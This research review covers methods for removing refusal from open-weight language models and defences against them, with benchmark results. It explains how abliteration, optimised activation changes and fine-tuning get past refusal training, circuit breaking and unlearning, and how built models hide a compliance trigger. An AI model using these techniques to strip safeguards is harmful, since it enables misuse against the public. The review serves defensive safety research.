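| Llama-2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 47.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.6% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 60.9% | 59.6% |

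These gains are large compared with the drawbacks, which are a loss of about one point on MMLU and refusals that some users will find tediously long. The gains fit Labunets's account, because an overview of email fraud and an overview of shoplifting start with different words.

However, the result may depend on where the attacker measured activations. The trained model writes an overview before it declines, but the attacker took the measurement before the model had written anything. Measuring activations where the overview ends might reveal a much better direction. The scoring may also favour the defence. The judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so an attacked model that wrote a harmless overview and then stopped would probably count as having refused.

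Abu Shairah and colleagues also found that the directions that reduced refusal most did more damage to the model. After abliteration, the extended-refusal version of Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 54.4% on MMLU, down from 59.6%, and its perplexity rose from 26.7 to 49.5. The original version lost 1.3 points, and its perplexity barely changed. If that pattern held against stronger attacks, it would be more useful than hiding the direction, because an attacker could not remove refusal without also making the model less capable.

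### The objection from image classifiers

Researchers have had a similar argument about image classifiers. An attacker changes an image's pixels slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, usually choosing the changes by computing a gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the result. Some defences made standard attacks fail by making the gradient useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that many classifiers with such defences were no more robust than before. The harmful changes still existed, and attackers could find them by approximating the gradient or getting it some other way.

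An attacker wants a change that makes the model comply, and the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts is only a shortcut to finding one. Someone with the weights can test any change by running the model, and can optimise a direction against the model's answers without computing those means. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions this way on undefended models. A defence that only makes the difference in means misleading has no obvious protection against such a search.

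It fits less well in others. An image attacker can compute a new change for every image, while someone who abliterates a model needs one edit that works on most requests and leaves the model's abilities intact. Such an edit may not exist for every model. If training has spread refusal through the same activations the model uses for ordinary work, even a better search will find only damaging edits. The losses in the abliterated extended-refusal models are weak evidence of this. An attacker who changes activations at run time has more freedom, because the change can differ between requests.

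Attackers also differ in skill. Many people who abliterate models run a public tool with its default settings, so a defence that defeats those settings would stop them for a while. But anyone can improve the tool, and the developer can't update weights that people have already downloaded.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

All six defences were tested against an attacker who measured the refusal direction again after the defence was in place. This test is stronger than the weakest kind, in which the attacker reuses a direction from the undefended model, but not much stronger, because each defence aims to spoil the new measurement.

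| Defence | Strongest adaptation in its own tests |
|---|---|
| INSEP | Removes several directions, or searches over layers and edit strengths |
| AMRA | Measures the difference in means again |
| Bait-and-Recover | Searches over layers and edit strengths |
| DDO | Measures again up to eight times, with earlier removals in place |
| Varied openings | Measures the difference in means again |
| Extended refusals | Measures again and picks the most damaging layer and token position |

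None of these tests optimises a new direction against the defended model's answers. Brugere and colleagues acknowledge this for INSEP. They say the attacks they did not test include the method of Wollschläger and colleagues and the 2026 attack by Piras and colleagues, which overcame circuit breaking on Mistral-7B. Brugere and colleagues also say that most of their attack prompts came from the same sources as INSEP's training prompts, but they report that the defence also held when the attacker used unrelated prompts.

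The closest available evidence comes from Muhamed and colleagues, who tested a repeated attack on Llama-3-8B. After each removal, the attacker measured the remaining difference between harmful and harmless activations and removed that too. A model defended with the version of DDO built to resist several removals complied with up to 65% of harmful requests. Two defences that train the whole model, RepBend (58%) and ReFAT (60%), did slightly better. Circuit breaking did worst of the four at 75%, although standard ablation had succeeded against it only 1.1% of the time.

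By the eighth round, the attack had lowered the DDO model's conversation score to 5.82 and the circuit-broken model's to 5.90, compared with 7.89 for the original Llama. Both could still hold a conversation, so the attacker had a usable model, though one clearly worse than an abliterated copy of an undefended model.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried hiding the refusal direction with simpler, linear edits. When the attacker measured the direction again, attacks succeeded 68% of the time against a defence that rotated it and 92% of the time against another linear disguise. The researchers think DDO does better because its decoy grows with the square of the refusal signal and so varies from prompt to prompt. AMRA also relies on linear edits, which is a reason to doubt that it would survive repeated measurement, but they did not test it.

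Brugere and colleagues claim that INSEP hinders attacks that begin by estimating a refusal direction, but say that it is "not an impossibility result against every attacker". They expect attackers to move on to nonlinear estimates of refusal, which no known weight-editing attack uses.

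## Seven defences compared under the same attacks

The developers of these defences mostly chose their own attacks, models and judges, so readers can't compare the reported success rates directly. Brugere and colleagues surveyed the earlier papers and found that each defence against abliteration had faced at most one kind of refusal removal. For their paper on INSEP, they therefore trained seven defences themselves and ran the same attacks on all of them. They also measured whether the defended models still gave usable answers.

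### Why a low harm score can mislead

A classifier that checks only for harmful help gives a perfect score to a model that writes gibberish, refuses everything or replies "I don't understand" to every request.

Some of the defended models came close to this. One trained with ART claimed not to understand a harmless request for a provocative blog headline. One edited with AMRA answered another harmless request with a broken, repetitive document. In a sample of 500 harmful prompts, the ART model dodged 163 with vague non-answers. Brugere and colleagues followed up by asking it to continue or repeating the request. It never gave harmful help, and 159 of the replies repeated the non-answer word for word. This kind of evasion doesn't help an attacker, but few developers would want to release such a model.

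Brugere and colleagues also trained a version of INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B without the part of the loss that preserves ordinary answers. With the refusal direction removed, this version had a harm score of 0.030, compared with 0.052 for the full method. But only 59% of its responses were coherent, compared with all of the full method's, so the harm score alone is a misleading way to rank the two.

### What the benchmark measured

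Besides INSEP, the benchmark covers Representation Rerouting (RR), latent adversarial training, ReFAT, ART, AMRA and Booster, which its developers designed to resist harmful fine-tuning.

Four of the five attacks edit the weights, and the fifth supplies the opening words of the answer. The first attack removes the difference-in-means direction, and the second removes the same direction but adds a fixed offset. The third removes several directions, as Piras and colleagues did, and the fourth searches automatically for the most effective edit. The first three use a layer chosen separately for each defended model to balance the loss of refusal against damage to ordinary behaviour.

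Brugere and colleagues trained each defence three times on each of eight models. The models came from six families and had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers ran each of the first three attacks three times on every trained copy, using a different sample of prompts each time. This gave 33 harm measurements for each pairing of defence and model, and showed how much results varied between training runs.

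The comparison scores each defence from 0 to 1 on harm, coherence, directness, over-refusal and MMLU accuracy. Harm is a classifier's average score for how far the attacked model helped with forbidden requests. Coherence is the share of responses that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. All the measures except harm appear to describe the defended model before any attack, so they show how much the defence degrades the model rather than how much the attack does.

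A composite score combines all five:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / undefended MMLU)

The middle term is the worst score among the three quality measures, so perfect grammar can't make up for refusing harmless requests. The last term penalises lost knowledge but doesn't reward gains.

With RR, Qwen2.5-7B's harm scores under the five attacks were 0.582, 0.797, 0.198, 0.909 and 0.098, averaging 0.517. The worst quality measure was 0.950, and MMLU accuracy was slightly above the undefended model's. The composite score is (1 − 0.517) × 0.950 × 1 = 0.459. The undefended model scored 0.470, so RR made Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse on this measure.

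### Representation Rerouting on eight models

The table gives RR's results at its default settings. Each cell shows the undefended model first and the RR model second. The first four score columns show harm, where lower is better. The composite also includes the attack with an offset.

| Model | One direction removed | Several directions removed | Automated search | Supplied opening | Coherence | Composite |
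|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.452 / 0.100 | 0.473 / 0.117 | 0.832 / 0.286 | 0.448 / 0.117 | 0.992 / 0.906 | 0.376 / 0.766 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.320 / 0.322 | 0.484 / 0.443 | 0.806 / 0.849 | 0.289 / 0.276 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.512 / 0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.121 / 0.123 | 0.173 / 0.174 | 0.847 / 0.833 | 0.090 / 0.089 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.660 / 0.648 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.720 / 0.010 | 0.658 / 0.012 | 0.893 / 0.013 | 0.773 / 0.010 | 1.000 / 0.621 | 0.251 / 0.583 |
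| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.801 / 0.797 | 0.197 / 0.198 | 0.847 / 0.909 | 0.101 / 0.098 | 0.990 / 0.990 | 0.470 / 0.459 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.484 / 0.175 | 0.513 / 0.183 | 0.563 / 0.227 | 0.442 / 0.157 | 0.996 / 0.673 | 0.527 / 0.539 |
| Phi-4 | 0.097 / 0.068 | 0.430 / 0.323 | 0.840 / 0.536 | 0.090 / 0.064 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.618 / 0.669 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.647 / 0.651 | 0.413 / 0.486 | 0.928 / 0.918 | 0.475 / 0.475 | 0.998 / 0.998 | 0.339 / 0.326 |
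| Mean | 0.455 / 0.281 | 0.418 / 0.242 | 0.820 / 0.571 | 0.339 / 0.161 | 0.996 / 0.898 | 0.469 / 0.563 |

The mean composite improves from 0.469 to 0.563, almost entirely because of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. The other six models improve by less than 0.01 on average.

The Mistral gain is also less impressive than it looks. Harm fell almost to zero, but over a third of the RR model's responses were incoherent. The model also refused 25% of harmless requests, up from 5.5%, so RR damaged more than the harmful answers it is meant to scramble. OLMo-2-13B had the same problem, and its composite barely changed. Phi-4 gained a little without becoming less coherent.

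That leaves Llama-3.2-1B as the clearest success, but a small improvement to the attack undid it. The main benchmark measures activations only at the last token of the prompt, although Arditi and colleagues' original method tries several positions. With the position fixed, none of the three attacks that remove known directions raised harm on the RR model above 0.135. When Brugere and colleagues instead selected the position from the last five tokens, the strongest of the three raised harm to 0.776, almost the same as on the undefended model (0.795).

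Undefended models can also appear safer under one attack than under another. Removing one direction from Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4 produced little harmful help, but the automated search raised harm to about 0.84 on both. Newer models are not reliably safer. Young compared five pairs of older and newer undefended open models and found that, after direction-based removal, the newer model kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than the older one, depending on the pair and method.

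### Retrained copies and published checkpoints

On OLMo-2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B, the RR models were almost identical to the undefended ones, probably because the training had little effect rather than because a working circuit breaker failed. RR should work best against attackers who supply the start of a harmful answer, as it did in Zou and colleagues' tests, but on these four models it changed harm under the same kind of attack by no more than 0.013.

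Brugere and colleagues ran Zou and colleagues' code on new base models instead of using any defended weights released by the original developers. They kept the code's learning rate, its 150 training steps and its choice of layers 10 and 20. The only adjustment they list is a lower rerouting weight for Mistral. Those settings suited Zou and colleagues' models, but the same number of steps can change one model's activations a great deal and another's hardly at all. A given layer number also falls at a different relative depth in each model, and Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 layers, so it has no layer 20.

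Copies trained with the same recipe can also differ. The composite of RR on Mistral-7B had a standard error of 0.086 over three training runs, and for AMRA on Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.197. A developer who trains several copies and releases the best one may publish a stronger model than the recipe usually produces. The mean of 0.563 is better read as a measure of how well RR's published settings transfer to new models than of how well a carefully tuned circuit breaker would perform.

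Brugere and colleagues did tune RR, training 100 versions on Qwen2.5-7B with different settings. The best composite they report is 0.763, up from 0.459. Harm for that version was 0.031 or lower on four of the attacks, so the training took effect. But removing the single difference-in-means direction still produced harm of 0.824, slightly more than on the undefended model. The search for settings measured harm using only the attack with an offset and the supplied openings, so it did not penalise this weakness. If the composite counted only the most damaging attack, this version would score about 0.16.

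### Average and worst-case attacks

An average over five attacks shows how broadly a defence works, but an attacker needs only one attack to succeed. Brugere and colleagues therefore also calculated the composite using only the most harmful attack on each model. In the next table, "lowest quality" is the lowest score for coherence, directness or acceptance of harmless requests on any base model.

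| Defence | Mean harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, worst attack | Lowest quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.783 |
| RR | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.621 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.132 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.103 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.897 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.928 |
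| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.170 |

INSEP has the best average on every base model and loses 7% of its composite when the attacker picks the strongest attack. RR loses 43% and drops from second place to fourth. The automated search was the strongest attack on RR for all eight models.

The results for latent adversarial training depended heavily on the attack. Its mean harm was 0.003 when attackers supplied the opening and 0.043 when they removed the direction with an offset, so it would have looked nearly perfect in a study that used only these two attacks. Its mean harm was 0.436 under plain removal and 0.506 under the automated search.

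AMRA has the second-lowest harm and the lowest average composite score, mostly because it broke models. Its harm on Gemma-2-2B was 0.007, but only 17% of the model's responses addressed the question. Latent adversarial training reduced harm on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.003, but the model refused 87% of harmless requests. With Booster, only 10% of Mistral-7B's responses were coherent.

ReFAT did worse than no defence on five of the eight models, though this may be due more to the rebuilt version than to the method. ReFAT, ART and AMRA have no public code, so Brugere and colleagues rebuilt them from their papers. Coalson and Hong had also found rebuilding ReFAT this way unreliable. When Brugere and colleagues tuned the three defences on Qwen2.5-7B with the same budget as RR, the best versions of AMRA, ART and ReFAT scored 0.743, 0.730 and 0.398. INSEP scored 0.864 without tuning.

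### How far to trust the ranking

Brugere and colleagues designed both the benchmark and INSEP, the defence that ranked first, and they chose INSEP's training data by running similar tests on one of the eight base models. This may have favoured INSEP, but its lead over the next defence is large. The order below first place depends on small choices. For example, ART moves ahead of RR, 0.540 to 0.529, if the supplied-opening attack is left out. On Mistral-7B, RR also narrowly beats even INSEP against the worst attack (0.581 to 0.559), although RR's output is incoherent.

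INSEP's success on Llama-3.2-1B isn't explained by overlap between the attack prompts and its training prompts. When Brugere and colleagues estimated the direction on that model from unrelated prompts, harm was 0.033, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model.

A more serious limit is that no attacker optimised a new direction, though Brugere and colleagues tested one alternative to the difference in means. On the defended Llama-3.2-1B, they trained a linear classifier that accounts for how much activations vary in each direction, which still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones easily. It ranked the harmful prompts higher 99.9% of the time, compared with 48.8%, about chance, for the difference in means.

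Removing the classifier's direction still produced harm of only 0.036, compared with 0.395 when Brugere and colleagues did the same to the undefended model. They conclude that the direction reflects what a prompt is about and has little to do with the decision to refuse. In the undefended model, it already separates the two groups at the first layer, before any refusal processing. This is good evidence that one obvious way around INSEP fails, but a search that directly rewards compliance might find a direction that a search for separability misses.

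INSEP was weaker when the attacker could choose the token position. The strongest of the three direction-based attacks then reached a harm score of 0.328 on Llama-3.2-1B. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced this to 0.133, but took 500 steps instead of 150. Developers can extend the defence to more positions this way, but only to those they anticipate.

None of the seven defences stopped harmful fine-tuning. After 100 steps on Llama-3.2-1B, the defended models had harm scores between 0.705 and 0.790, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. INSEP scored 0.717.

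### Models that behave safely but are easy to push

The benchmark's weight edits apply the same change to every request, whereas a run-time attacker can compute a new one each time. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can look safe in ordinary tests and still be very vulnerable to this kind of run-time attack.

They deliberately built such models by training each of three small open models to refuse harmful requests in normal use but comply when a particular small vector was added at a middle layer. Without that vector, the fragile models complied with 0 to 5% of direct harmful requests, no more than the originals did. A classifier using activations from the models' responses failed to distinguish the fragile models from the originals.

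Jiang and colleagues then attacked both versions with activation changes optimised separately for each request. The attacker knew the layer but not the built-in direction, and each change could be at most 6% of a typical activation's length. As a control, the researchers tried random changes of the same size. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model complied with.

| Model | Original, optimised change | Original, random change | Fragile, optimised change | Fragile, random change |
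|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 1% | 54% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 5% | 86% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 12% | 82% | 7% |

The random changes had little effect, so the fragile models were not simply sensitive to noise. They failed when the changes were made in a specific direction, which the optimiser could find without help.

This proves that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The original Qwen model is a partial exception, since it complied with nearly half the requests under attack without any special training. The result also matters for testing defences. INSEP, for example, reshapes activations while keeping behaviour the same, so developers can't tell from its refusals alone how far its activations are from those that lead to compliance.

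Jiang and colleagues ran similar tests on five released models with 60 harmful requests each. One was Zou and colleagues' published circuit-broken Llama-3-8B, which complied with none of the requests under optimised changes, steering or random changes. The undefended Llama-3-8B complied with only 2% under optimised changes and 8% under steering, so these attacks can't show how much the defence helps. This limits what can be concluded from the large difference between the published model and the retrained RR models that hardly changed. Piras and colleagues' stronger mid-layer attack also overcame the published circuit-broken Mistral-7B.

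## Whether removing the harmful capability holds better than guarding it

Most of the defences described so far leave a model able to write harmful answers and try to stop it from doing so. Someone who controls the activations needs to find only one internal state that leads to the answer. If the model never learned the facts that the answer needs, steering cannot recover them.

Circuit breaking aims to make a model unable to write harmful text, rather than only training it to refuse. But Representation Rerouting (RR) trains only an adapter, so the model may still contain the knowledge, with access to it blocked. This was the case for the circuit-broken models that answered science questions well once they were given the password.

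### Telling hidden knowledge from missing knowledge

A model that fails a test of hazardous knowledge may lack the knowledge or may only fail to use it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to distinguish these cases. Removal has failed if an attacker can recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, or by training the model on text largely unrelated to the missing knowledge. Neither method supplies the facts, so any knowledge that returns must still have been in the weights.

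This works only if the attack does not supply the answers itself. Naming one of four options takes only two bits, so an attacker who fits a separate change to the activations for each question could push the model toward the right letter. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, therefore fitted each attack to one set of questions and used the same attack on others.

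### What attacks recovered after unlearning

Łucki and colleagues tested RMU, the unlearning method from which RR grew. They used a public copy of the open model Zephyr-7B that had been trained with RMU to remove hazardous knowledge. They measured accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing scores 25%. RMU had cut accuracy from 64.4% to 29.9%. Removing one direction per layer from the activations restored accuracy to 64.7% and left general knowledge intact. Fine-tuning the model instead on ten examples without hazardous material restored accuracy to 61.6%.

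RMU held up worse than ordinary refusal training. Łucki and colleagues also trained Zephyr to refuse the same kind of questions, and this version's accuracy recovered only to 50.7% when they removed directions and to 57.0% after the ten examples. They concluded that RMU mostly obscures knowledge. However, a model can regain test accuracy without becoming useful. An optimised prefix to the prompt raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%, but its answers in conversation were often wrong and overconfident.

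They thought making activations perpendicular, as RR does, was more promising than RMU's random target. Che and colleagues tested both, along with six other unlearning methods, on Llama-3-8B. They used five attacks that work through the prompt and six that tamper with the model: changing the input embeddings, changing activations at an early layer, deleting unimportant weights (pruning), and three kinds of fine-tuning.

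They saved eight copies from each training run and compared methods using the copy with the best unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

For RR this is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96, the highest of the eight methods, compared with 0.84 for RMU. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for five of the methods. ELM trains a model to write as if it didn't know the subject, and TAR is the tamper-resistance method that other researchers combined with ART.

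| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

When attacked with prompts alone, RR looks very much as if it has removed the harmful capability. But tampering restored 40 of the 44 percentage points that RR had taken away (91%), compared with 31 of 44 (70%) for RMU and 64% to 67% for three other methods. TAR was the exception, but its model could barely write fluently.

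Fine-tuning was the most effective of the tampering attacks, so the fourth column is better evidence that the knowledge survived than that changing activations can recover it. The latent attack also acted below the two layers where RR's loss applies, so RR's adapters higher up could still respond to it. An attack above those layers may do better, as the later mid-layer attack on Mistral-7B suggests.

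A single training step on harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those papers don't teach the hazardous facts, so the gains seem to be strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but better guessing could also explain some of them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. A model that rises from 26% to 51% may therefore have regained little more than the ability to guess well. RR's 66% is too high for guessing to be the whole explanation.

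### Internal attacks as a forecast of prompt attacks

A company that hosts its model has a different reason to care about tampering. Its users can only send prompts, but the company can't test every prompt. Attacking the activations might show what the model could do in response to a prompt nobody has thought of.

Che and colleagues tested 65 models, the eight copies from each method plus a published TAR model. Models that revealed more knowledge under embedding attacks, activation attacks, pruning or harmless fine-tuning also tended to reveal more under prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology text recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65, so a developer could use it as a cautious upper estimate of what prompts can recover. The UK AI Security Institute then ran its own prompt attack, which most of the researchers had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat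 this attack on 60 models, but only the results of pruning and harmless fine-tuning still clearly correlated with its results.

The 65 models are weaker evidence for forecasting than their number suggests, because they come from eight methods applied to one base model, and copies from the same training run resemble each other. Che and colleagues also attacked nine released versions of Llama-3-8B, eight of which had been trained to refuse. Tampering got past all eight, but with so few models they found no clear link between how well tampering worked and how well their own prompt attacks did. Tampering can also give a far too cautious estimate of what prompt attacks can recover. For RR, the best tampering attack recovered 40 points, while the best prompt attack recovered 2.

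### Leaving the knowledge out

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge a model already has. A developer can instead delete the relevant documents from the training data before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with documents on biology relevant to biological weapons, and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

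The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining text. One model was trained without any of the flagged documents. For another, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training, and those it classified as harmless were kept. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

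For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training, to the unfiltered model. To limit the effect of guessing, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second version of the test, in which they presented each answer separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better on the first version and filtering did slightly better on the second, where the filtered models scored no higher than chance.

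The circuit-broken and filtered models differed most clearly after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which have almost nothing to do with biological weapons. The circuit-broken models quickly regained the knowledge, but the filtered models did not. By the test Łucki and colleagues proposed, circuit breaking had blocked the knowledge without removing it, while the filtered models had little or nothing to recover.

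O'Brien and colleagues optimised a single change to the activations and applied it to every question. It raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores more than they expected, but failed when the models couldn't compare the options. They suspect that the change brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which is plausible, since a model can learn those from any exam. Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training resisted this attack better on multiple choice, while filtering resisted it better on the version that prevented comparison. Models with both defences did better than models with either one alone.

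This is the best evidence in favour of removal, but the models were weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, four points above the score from always choosing the longest option, so the filter had fairly little knowledge to keep out. They also skipped the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A capable model might infer the removed knowledge from the remaining data. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), a study of models trained on protein sequences, cites work by Rathi and Radford (2026) in which filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models. It also notes that Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue to the sizes that worry people.

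### Retraining a filtered model

An attacker with the weights can try to teach the model what the filter left out. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the research papers that WMDP's creators had collected for unlearning. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the circuit-broken ones.

They don't claim that this is enough. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run 10,000, since the extra steps would cost very little. They reply that good training text would be harder to get than computing time. The attack used 24,453 documents, and WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. A collection of truly dangerous material might take more money and expertise. But nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need, and a well-funded group could pay for it.

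*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that a developer who wants a model with the filtered knowledge can add it back fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find this quite expensive. It recommends filtering as the safer choice for now because safeguards added after pretraining are weak.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) makes relearning harder still by filtering the data and also interleaving ordinary pretraining with steps that make the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. In their test, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Łucki and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2024, when less knowledge could be recovered after an unlearning method of the same general kind than after RMU, though that method also did more damage to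 general knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi report that the trade-off improves as models grow, but they measured prediction of medical text, and helping someone with a weapon requires more than that.

### Supplying the facts in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information it is given, so a user can paste in the missing facts or let the model search for them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

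Circuit breaking helped when the prompt supplied the facts, because it acts on activations about the topic wherever the facts came from. Circuit-broken models, filtered or not, often failed to answer correctly even when the answer was in the prompt. But none of the defences held when the attacker fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering therefore doesn't stop an attacker who has the weights and can supply the missing information.

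O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person who can find the right passage could read it without a model. That is fair for simple facts, but less convincing for work that combines many sources or needs someone to explain them. Such work is a large part of what people use models for, and the 1,000 questions don't test it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a different way to remove knowledge, but predicts that it will have the same weakness. During pretraining, the method steers what the model learns about a topic into a chosen set of weights, which the developer then deletes. One training run produces two models, a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. The tests removed knowledge of Spanish or of Wikipedia's biology content from models with 64 and 254 million parameters, so they provide little evidence yet about removing hazardous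 knowledge from a large model.

### Why filtering doesn't remove willingness

Most harmful requests don't depend on rare facts. A threatening letter or a fraudulent email takes ordinary writing skill, and a developer can't filter that skill out. The model's only protection against such requests is to decline them, and the refusal direction controls whether it does.

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering training data removes knowledge more readily than propensities. Precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts. Propensities such as rudeness or a readiness to comply don't require precise knowledge, and a model can pick them up almost anywhere. This distinction would explain why some models trained by Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues (both 2025) on data filtered for toxic and harmful text became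 easier to attack with prompts after safety training. Both teams suggested that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour in order to avoid it, but O'Brien and colleagues think this applies only to propensities. When they attacked models from Maini and colleagues' project, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The distinction fits these results, but O'Brien and colleagues have not tested it directly.

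Maini and colleagues' approach, safety pretraining, combines filtering with rewriting unsafe passages as educational text, tagging harmful content, and including examples of refusals. They released versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained with different combinations of these methods. Agnihotri and colleagues then removed a refusal direction from each version.

The version with filtering and rewriting refused the most harmful prompts before the attack but answered many of them afterwards. Filtering alone did not protect refusal either. Adding tags or refusals to the rewritten text reduced the damage, and the version that combined all the methods lost the least refusal. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that using several kinds of safety data spreads the safety signal across more of the model, so a single edit can't remove it.

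The results are also consistent with the attack having missed its target. It used the same unusual estimate of the refusal direction that left Qwen3 unaffected, and it removed only one direction. In a version that kept refusing, refusal may have been spread across many directions or lain along one that the estimate didn't find. The study also used only 50 harmful prompts per model, so small differences between versions are weak evidence. It makes a good case against judging a recipe by refusal rates alone, because the version that looked safest before the attack was among those whose refusal rates fell most.

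### Building a control into pretraining

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, also start at pretraining, but they add a control and leave the knowledge in place. Their model, Mancelle-3B, takes a second input besides the text, a list of features that the next stretch of text should or shouldn't have. A separate part of the model processes the list, and the part that generates text can read the result but can't change it. During pretraining, the list describes what actually comes next, so the model learns to rely on it. In use, the model predicts each new list from the text so far, and a developer steers the model by blending in the features they want. The wording of a prompt can therefore still influence the list.

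The control held up well against prompts. Castillo and colleagues steered Mancelle-3B toward 50 concepts and had a language model search for wording that would cancel the steering. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept, while two ordinary models of similar size, steered by an instruction in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%.

Then they gave the attacker access to the activations. The attacker estimated each concept's direction by difference in means and subtracted it from the residual stream. The table gives the largest share of the concept score that this subtraction removed while the text kept at least 80% of its fluency.

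| Model and steering method | Concept score removed |
|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B, control fitted from examples | 39% |
| Mancelle-3B, control set from a written description | 23% |
| Ordinary models, steering vector from difference in means | 51–65% |
| Ordinary models, separate fine-tuning for each concept | 35–43% |
| Ordinary models, instruction in the prompt | 10–16% |

Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of attack weakens their control about as much as it weakens ordinary steering. It weakened the prompt instruction least, though that instruction had done badly against adversarial wording. The figures are rough (the 95% interval for the 39% figure is 17% to 46%), and two of the three ordinary models expressed some concepts so faintly that there was little to remove.

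The experiment steered toward topics and did not test refusal or hazardous knowledge. But a refusal control built the same way would probably have the same weakness, because the list of features can affect the answer only by changing the residual stream, which an attacker with the weights can also change.
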